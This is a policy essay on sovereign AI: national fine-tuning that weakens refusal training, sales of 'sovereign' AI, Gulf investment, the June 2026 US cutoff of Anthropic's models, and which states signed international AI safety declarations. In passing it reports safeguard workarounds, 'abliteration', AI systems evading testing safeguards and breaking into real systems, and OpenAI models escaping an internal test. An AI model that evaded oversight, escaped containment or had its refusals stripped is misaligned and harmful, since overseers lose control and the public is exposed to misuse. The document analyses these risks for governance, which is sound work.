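Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a local team can weaken that training without meaning to. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small open models on 1,000 harmless questions and answers, in English and in eight translations. They then gave each version 440 requests that a model should refuse, both in English and in the language of the fine-tuning. Including repeats and different settings, they evaluated 357 models.

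The effects varied by model and language. Some versions became several times more likely to comply with harmful requests, while others refused more often. A model's score on a knowledge test could stay about the same while its safeguards changed a good deal, so general ability was a poor guide to safety. English tests also missed changes that appeared in the other language.

A ministry therefore can't assume that the base model's safety results still hold for its national version, and has to test again in its own language. The size of the problem in real national models is unknown, since Hawkins and colleagues tested none of them and used models of at most 4 billion parameters. The larger models in their sample changed less than the smallest.

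*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes similar findings and applies them to African projects, which may weaken a model's safeguards by teaching it a new language. It also covers research in which safeguards were less reliable when a single request mixed languages. Many people in Africa mix languages in ordinary conversation, so testing one language at a time would miss a normal way of using the product.

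The tests can be unreliable too. Evaluators often use a second model, called a guard, to judge whether answers are harmful, and the guard may understand some languages badly. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compares one guard with human labels, three other automated judges and human readers. A government whose language is rare online may have to pay people to read the answers. It can also try mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data, one of the repairs the paper tests.

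### How companies and governments sell sovereignty

*Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency* (Jang, 2025) studies how the phrase "sovereign AI" spread. Jang collected all 485 news articles in the Nexis Uni database that contained the phrase by April 19, 2025, and applied critical discourse analysis, which examines whose interests a way of speaking serves.

The earliest article to use the phrase "sovereign AI" appeared on the British site WalesOnline in February 2023. The phrase then spread to India, South Korea, Germany, Australia, France and elsewhere. Nvidia heavily promoted it while turning to governments as customers, and presented itself as a supplier of cultural and economic autonomy. Governments described sovereign AI as essential to competitiveness. Public discussion mostly left out that the chips, software and licences remained under American control. Jang concludes that the language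 helps governments justify spending and present dependence as empowerment.

The description of Nvidia's role is convincing. The claim about what the coverage left out is harder to assess, because Jang's two-page paper doesn't count the articles that mention dependence. A search for one phrase also misses articles that criticise the same projects in other words. And the sample ends 14 months before the United States cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models, a move that made dependence a main subject of the debate.

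Ray (2025), in *Sovereign remedies*, traces the popularity of the phrase "sovereign AI" to a summit in Dubai in February 2024, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said every country needs it. Huang had just toured Asia, where Nvidia was arranging collaborations on national models and supercomputers. Ray's definition has four parts: legality, economic competitiveness, national security and "value alignment", meaning agreement with a country's political and constitutional values. A system could plausibly meet all four criteria without anyone having tested whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

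Companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that this lets them define sovereignty on their own terms, and Stanford HAI's *Sovereignty for Sale* describes the offers as "varied and difficult to parse". *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* (Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls the business "sovereignty as a service" and points out that a company selling software by subscription can update it remotely or turn it off. The cloud offers from Amazon, Microsoft and Google typically include encryption and control over where data stay. These features protect customers from foreign snooping but don't show them how a model behaves.

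In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme coordinated with the US government that offered other governments help with building data centres, versions of ChatGPT adapted to local languages and services, and further work on safety controls. The United Arab Emirates became the first partner, with the Stargate UAE data centre project. A partner gets computing power in its own territory, but OpenAI still owns ChatGPT and its weights. Unless the contract provides otherwise, OpenAI tests the model and decides when it changes. Russia's offer of sovereign models to poorer countries also leaves open who owns the weights, tests the models and decides when they change.

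The US government has its own sales programme, the American AI Exports Program. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) explains that foreign partners decide how to configure the systems and which rules govern their use, while the chips, frontier models and cloud services stay American. CNAS (2026) recommends adding open-weight models to the programme, because buyers can adapt and audit them without relying on American servers. That would help any government with competent evaluators, but it would also spread models that nobody can recall, so the case for it weakens as the models become more dangerous.

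### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf states can afford much more than a national label. Joshi reports that the Emirates have spent about $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain plans to invest over $100 billion and build data centres with a capacity of 2,200 megawatts.

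Both countries' strategies predate this spending and put leadership first. The Emirates want to be a world leader in AI by 2031, and the last of their strategy's eight objectives is strong governance and effective regulation. In its 2020 strategy, Saudi Arabia aimed to rank among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030 and to have laws that would attract AI companies. Appeals to a particular civilization play a small part. The Emirates present open models such as Falcon and Jais as ways to promote Arabic culture, but this largely concerns language.

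*National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (Bendob, 2026) compares the AI or digital strategies of 11 Arab states for the Arab Monetary Fund. A program searched the strategies for terms about infrastructure, skills, innovation, and regulation and ethics, and gave a term more weight if one strategy used it often and few others used it. Infrastructure scored highest by a wide margin, and regulation and ethics were less prominent. This weighting favors what is distinctive about each strategy over what they share, so a safety principle that all 11 governments endorse could score low.

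Bendob also compared the texts with an International Monetary Fund index of how prepared countries are for AI. The Emirates scored 0.63 and Saudi Arabia 0.58, while Algeria came last with 0.37. Bendob calls regulation and ethics the region's weakest area, with an average of 0.115, but the study's table shows a lower average for digital infrastructure, 0.111. The countries differ most on regulation and ethics, where the Emirates lead with 0.17. None of these measures covers whether a government can test a model for dangerous capabilities.

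US conditions on chip exports probably constrain Gulf companies more than either strategy does. The Emirates at first worked with both Chinese and American suppliers, but in 2023 the Biden administration restricted chip exports to the country because of its ties to Chinese technology companies. The Emirates then reduced their use of Chinese technology and, in Joshi's account, aligned their security standards with America's. Woodward and Rogoyski describe export conditions and limits on cooperation with China as requirements for a planned five-gigawatt AI campus, and write that Saudi Arabia is following the same pattern. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to Humain and to G42, the Emirates' main AI company, on condition that both meet strict security and reporting requirements.

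These terms are mainly meant to stop chips and technology from reaching China. They also help safety somewhat, because a well-guarded data centre makes it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model. But a company could comply fully and still release a model without testing whether it deceives its operators.

The Emirates also fund sovereign computing abroad. In February 2026, G42 agreed with an Emirati university and the American chip company Cerebras to build a supercomputer in India with Emirati money. India's rules will govern it, and the data must stay in the country. Joshi sees this as a promising example of "managed interdependence", because India gets computing power under its own law and the Emirates gain a position in a huge market.

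It is less clear what India's rules would require if someone trained a powerful model there. The machine should reach 8 exaflops, or 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If that advertised speed applies to the kind of arithmetic used in training, a training run at 40 per cent of it would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 36 days. India's AI guidelines are mostly voluntary, so legal authority over the machine would not by itself lead to a safety test.

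G42 reportedly wants to build, own and operate similar facilities for other governments. Yew and colleagues compare today's offers with the build-operate-transfer schemes of the 19th century, in which European companies built railways and ports abroad. Those schemes at least provided for a transfer. A government that uses G42 facilities should find out whether it will ever own the machines and whether its inspectors can enter them in the meantime.

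### Access in exchange for safety promises

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the workaround was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

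Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable two weeks later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. If Sacks was right, this was an effective safety measure that would have been impossible with an open-weight model. But other governments whose companies and agencies relied on Fable had no say in when access ended or what had to change before it resumed.

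Five days after the order, researchers from Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on AI sovereignty. The resulting memo, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, raises the possibility of the United States offering countries assured access to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments. The idea is only an outline, but it has some appeal, because even a country that can do most things with cheaper models may want the best ones for a few important tasks. That would give it a reason to accept inspections or incident reporting.

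Lack of trust is the main obstacle. According to Stanford FSI, many governments don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and most foreign reactions to the June order concerned the American "kill switch" rather than what Fable might be able to do. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis, and Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington.

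Under the proposal, a promise of safety is easier to enforce if the United States can withdraw access when a country breaks it, but the more easily it can do so, the less the country can rely on the assurance of access. Published criteria, a notice period and a judgement by someone other than the US government would all help. The June order had no published criteria and gave customers no notice.

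Many countries also have little to bargain with. Stanford FSI suggests that India could offer data and Brazil energy, but sees no clear leverage for states without such assets. Not every government worries about catastrophic risks as much as American researchers do. In many poorer countries, the pressing concern is that AI will take informal work or make labour cheaper. A government that considers catastrophic risks remote might sign a safety commitment to get access and then do very little to fulfil it.

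ICT4Peace (2026) proposes a more specific bargain. Binding rules would cover only loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm, and would apply only to systems above a threshold of computing power and capability. Governments would keep full discretion over content, data and industrial policy. In return, countries would get help adapting open models and sharing computing power. States that care about sovereignty seem more likely to accept this, since they could keep their values tests and data laws.

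Access to a model doesn't by itself give a country influence over how the developer trains it. Uppsala University (2026) uses this point to argue for a multinational partnership that would develop its own models. Members could put trustworthiness ahead of speed, though the proposal's supporters concede that a partnership wouldn't automatically favour safety. It would also need to secure enough chips and electricity.

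### More developers, or fewer ways to enforce a rule?

One objection to sovereign AI is that it creates more developers, many of whom have little experience of testing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as spreading rapidly while safety practices remain uneven across the industry. But for now, most national models are too weak to add much to the most serious risks. A national version of Llama also gives few new options to a criminal, who can already download Llama and train away its safeguards.

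The objection will become stronger as capable models get cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a national programme with an eighth of today's frontier computing power could match today's best models in two years, by the end of 2028. Open models are improving too. In British and American tests, the safeguards on China's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting a simulated attack on a company network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

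Having more developers probably adds the most risk when a country trains a model from scratch, because no earlier developer has examined it. Such a model also best fits the term "sovereign". A government that wants one should set up its testing team before the model is ready, and that team could share methods and staff with other countries' institutes.

The opposite worry is that a dependent state can't enforce any safety rule. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) acknowledges that leading developers often know more than their customers about how they trained and tested a model and which signs of catastrophic risk they look for. A ministry that rents a model can't inspect its weights for hidden faults, and might not notice if the model changed overnight.

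A country that relies on foreign models still has some control over safety. The EU can regulate American developers because they want access to its customers, although a small country doesn't have the same leverage. Every government can also make rules for its own offices and companies, whoever made the model. It can limit which systems an AI agent may reach, keep records of what the agent does and require a person to approve risky actions. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term danger comes from poor containment, as in OpenAI's July incident. Any organisation can improve containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model.

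Running an open-weight model locally gives a state the most freedom to inspect and change it, but nobody can withdraw the model everywhere if it turns out to be dangerous. Access to a hosted model can end within hours, for good reasons or bad ones. For hospital records or tax advice, a well-tested local model seems the better choice, because the service has to keep working and doesn't need the most powerful AI. A system that can find unknown software flaws may be safer if somebody can still switch it off.

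Governments that rent such systems could bargain for better terms, including access for their safety institutes, notice before a model changes and prompt reports of incidents. The Emirates are in a good position to ask for these terms because they have spent heavily on AI and have already accepted American conditions on chips and on China.

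## Do states that stress leadership or sovereignty make fewer international safety commitments?

A government that relies on AI from abroad can bargain with its supplier, and it can also seek safety commitments from other governments. Since 2023, most of these commitments have come from a series of AI summits, and none of the summit commitments is legally binding. Among the largest states in AI, those that stress leadership or catching up tend to stay out of the more demanding texts. Stressing sovereignty shows no such pattern. Canada and Russia both do so heavily, but Canada has signed all the main texts and Russia only one.

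### Who signed what

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In autumn 2026 two groups of governments published texts outside the summit series. Norway and Finland led the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September, and France led the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9.

| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Call for Control 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
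|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| India | Yes | Ministers only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Commission president | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
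| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Ministers only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Seoul summit produced one text for leaders and another for ministers. Both autumn 2026 calls stayed open to new signatories, so the last two columns use the first list for the September call and the November 10 list for the Paris Call. A "no" doesn't always mean that a state refused to sign. Britain didn't invite Russia to Bletchley, for example.

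### More names on thinner texts

| Text | Countries | Main promise | Severe risks named | Sovereignty as a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28 | Identify shared risks and keep meeting | Catastrophic harm, misuse, loss of control | Approaches may differ with national circumstances |
| Seoul, leaders | 10 | Cooperate on safety science | In general terms | None, but a commitment to "democratic values" |
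| Seoul, ministers | 27 | Work out thresholds for severe risk | Help with chemical or biological weapons, evading human oversight | None of note |
| Paris 2025 | About 60 | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | No | Countries own their strategies |
| New Delhi | Over 80 | Voluntary principles for sharing AI's benefits | No | Respect for national sovereignty is a principle |
| Call for Control | About 20 | Support compulsory testing and explore a world body | Systems that evade safeguards and break into others | None; it proposes international verification |
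| Paris Call | 9 | Common evaluation framework and incident sharing | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; loss of control | National authorities set or recognise the standards |

The Bletchley signatories, including China and the United States, agreed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, as quoted on the blog page *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. Silicon UK's *UK, US, China, EU Sign Declaration Of AI's Danger* (2023) reported that they considered AI a potential catastrophe for humanity. The declaration's own wording was a little more cautious, referring to a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

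A narrower agreement the next day drew far fewer countries. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU recognised the importance of working with leading companies on testing. China wasn't among them, but this isn't much evidence of Beijing's attitude, because Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had reserved some sessions for "like-minded" countries. Six months later, the same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text from the AI Seoul Summit, the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). It included a promise to protect democratic values, which the Chinese government could hardly have signed even if invited. So including shared values in a safety agreement can also keep a rival out.

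The ministers at Seoul came closest to a measurable commitment when they planned to agree on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, although Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* found the text short on specifics. India and the United Arab Emirates signed it. Sixteen companies separately promised, in The Korea Times's (2024) summary, not to develop highly advanced AI that people can't control if the companies cannot mitigate the risks. One of them, China's Zhipu AI, therefore made a more specific promise than its government did.

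Governments were supposed to settle the thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025, but TVC News reports that the summit "went the other way". In the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories only took note of the earlier voluntary commitments on safety. They offered more on energy, including an observatory for AI's electricity use. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) observed in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* that the text had 32 more signatories than Bletchley's and no concrete measures. Sources differ on the number of signatories. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) counted 58 countries on the day, while Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counted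 61, plus the EU and the African Union Commission.

The New Delhi declaration drew still more endorsements, from 88 countries and international organisations at first and 91 by the later count in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. "Secure and trusted AI" was one of its seven themes, which the Indian hosts called *chakras*. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

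The totals alone don't prove that governments sign only texts that require nothing of them, because longer guest lists explain part of the growth in signatories. Every country at Bletchley signed. Participants from over 100 countries came to Paris, but only about 60 countries signed. Comparing how the same state responded to different texts gives better evidence. The United States endorsed New Delhi's voluntary principles but neither of the autumn calls, and Russia's only signature in the table is on the New Delhi text.

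### What governments said when they refused

At the Paris summit, Vance presented the American position that regulation was the danger. The British government gave almost the opposite reason for refusing to sign the declaration. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. If that was the real reason, Britain refused to sign because it found the text too weak.

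This reason is respectable, but it fits badly with Britain's decision a year later to endorse the New Delhi text, which was no stronger on frontier risks. This time the United States endorsed the text too. A wish to stay close to Washington explains both of Britain's decisions more easily, but it doesn't explain why Britain joined the Paris Call in November 2026 when the United States didn't.

The available explanation for the American absence from the autumn texts comes from a leader on the other side. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, told the Wall Street Journal that he hears the American president saying that only "beating China in the competition" matters. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, report that leaders and their aides see Washington as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that powers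 American growth and share prices. This account includes both competition with China and economic interests, but doesn't separate their effects.

The American position has changed over time. Under Biden, the United States signed at Bletchley and signed both texts at Seoul. Since Trump made dominance the aim, it has endorsed only the least demanding text. The president and the language changed together, as they did in domestic policy, so this record can't show which one mattered. But when domestic safety measures returned after the incidents of 2026, the United States made no equivalent international commitments. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the November discussions but the United States didn't sign.

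### The two calls of autumn 2026

In the September call, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders pointed to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems. They wanted "mandatory pre-deployment testing" by companies, shared reporting of serious incidents, and an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The first list had leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

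Two of those signatories stress sovereignty or leadership in AI. Canada's strategy is full of sovereignty language, but Mark Carney signed and, according to Zeff and colleagues, proposed a global "technology stability" body. The Emirates, which want to be a world leader in AI by 2031, also signed. France, the country most attached to European sovereignty, did not, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted at the time.

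The signatures may have committed these states to little. The leaders asked companies to adopt mandatory testing but did not specify who would require it. Canada could require it by law for companies that operate there, but its own strategy does not propose this. Most of the other countries have no frontier developer, so their leaders were calling for limits on American and Chinese firms.

The Paris Call goes into more detail. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed on the day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and no longer lists the Japanese company Sakana AI. Google and Meta did not sign.

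Governments and companies agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and share information on serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents. Governments also promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The most useful promise is the developers' commitment to have ways of shutting down a model "including during training and internal use". OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test in July. Chinese rules don't cover that situation, and EU rules may not. Developers also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", editing an open model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

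Qualifications weaken the promise. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments will only explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The Call has no deadlines and no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak to be effective. Its supporters also seem to have changed the wording over time. The Canadian copy lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the urgent priorities. The copy on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) page adds verification, which would let outsiders check the other three.

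Sovereignty appears here in a mild form. Developers must meet standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so each state keeps the final decision over its own companies. This is compatible with serious safety policy if the authorities are capable, but a French company and an American one could face tests of different strictness and both comply.

### How much can ten states prove?

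Suppose we count the United States, China, Russia and South Korea as the four states that talk most about winning a race or catching up in one. None of them appears on either autumn list, while five of the other six appear on at least one. This looks like a real pattern, because if five of the ten states had been chosen at random, the chance that all five would come from outside that group is 6 in 252, or 2.4 per cent.

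But the Emirates also want to lead. If we move them into the first group, one of its five members is a signatory, compared with four of five in the other group. The probability of a split at least that lopsided arising by chance is 26 in 252, about 10 per cent. So whether the result is striking depends on a debatable judgement about one country's language. The ten cases also aren't independent, since France is part of the EU and the table counts both.

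A country's interest in protecting its AI industry could produce the same pattern. The United States and China are both in the first group, and both have frontier companies that an international body would constrain. To separate the two explanations, we would need a country that has a large frontier industry but doesn't talk of winning, or one that boasts of dominance but has no industry to protect. No country of the first kind exists yet. Russia is perhaps nearest to the second, but its isolation since the invasion of Ukraine would be enough to keep it off most lists of signatories.

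The table can hardly show whether states that stress sovereignty make fewer commitments, because nearly all ten governments use sovereignty language. Canada and France signed the Paris Call, while China, Russia and India did not. Some people even present sovereignty as the reason to cooperate. In the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), the signatories of a call to mid-sized economies warned that countries without their own models or chips must choose "between dependence and weakness", and said they could avoid this by working together.

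### The United Nations and the BRICS

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to civilian AI. The panel's 40 experts are to review the evidence each year without prescribing policy. Governments held the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Every UN member can state its position there, unlike at summits, where hosts can choose their guests, but the Dialogue isn't a treaty negotiation.

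The United States opposed even this panel. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, the United States voted against and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" central control of AI by international bodies, and he appealed to the independence and sovereignty of nations. He was plainly invoking sovereignty to limit cooperation, though his government is better known for talking about dominance. A few days after the vote on the panel, the United States endorsed New Delhi's voluntary text, so it apparently objects to institutions more than to declarations.

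On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for much more, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). That deadline seems very short given the American position.

The BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and the Emirates, want the UN at the centre of AI governance. But in their Rio de Janeiro declaration of July 2025, the leaders wrote that governance should respect sovereignty and operate under national rules, as well as mitigate risks. They put most of their emphasis on development and access to technology, much as China does in its proposed organisation. This emphasis needn't prevent stronger safety commitments, since South Africa and the Emirates both signed the September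 call with its proposal for international verification, although Russia, China and India did not.

### What could rivals work on together?

Much of the practical cooperation happens among people who test AI systems. Computer Weekly's *10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* (2024) reported that the ten countries and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit to launch a network of safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members, mostly American allies, included Kenya and Singapore but not China, Russia, India or the United Arab Emirates.

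In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the British and American institutes had done. The new name describes a narrower purpose of making tests comparable, leaving governments to judge what risk is acceptable. This could be a loss, but it could also keep the United States involved, since measuring models is easier to reconcile with the goal of American dominance than regulating them. The network is still relevant because the Paris Call's signatories gave it a role in sharing evaluation methods and results with countries in different regions.

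A network of allies doesn't bring together the United States and China, the pair of countries that matters most. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines what the two could study together without harming themselves. It considers four dangers: joint work might advance dangerous capabilities for everyone, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

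These dangers vary with the subject. Tests for dangerous capabilities are hard to share safely, because a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid reveals something about how to do it. Shared infrastructure carries the risk of sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues found verification and common protocols more promising. Both sides would benefit from a way to confirm, without exposing the model, that a data centre ran only the declared training, and this would not improve either side's weapons.

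### Weapons as a harder case

One would expect sovereignty to block agreement completely on military AI. The summit texts leave the subject out, and the 2025 Paris signatories specified that they were dealing only with civil uses. The United States voted for UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, then joined Russia in voting against the one in 2025.

On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

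Both states accepted a negotiation despite their strong attachment to sovereignty. The conference's consensus rule made this easier, because any government can block the final text, so agreeing to draft rules meant giving up very little. The governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding, and that decision will need the consent of both the United States and Russia.
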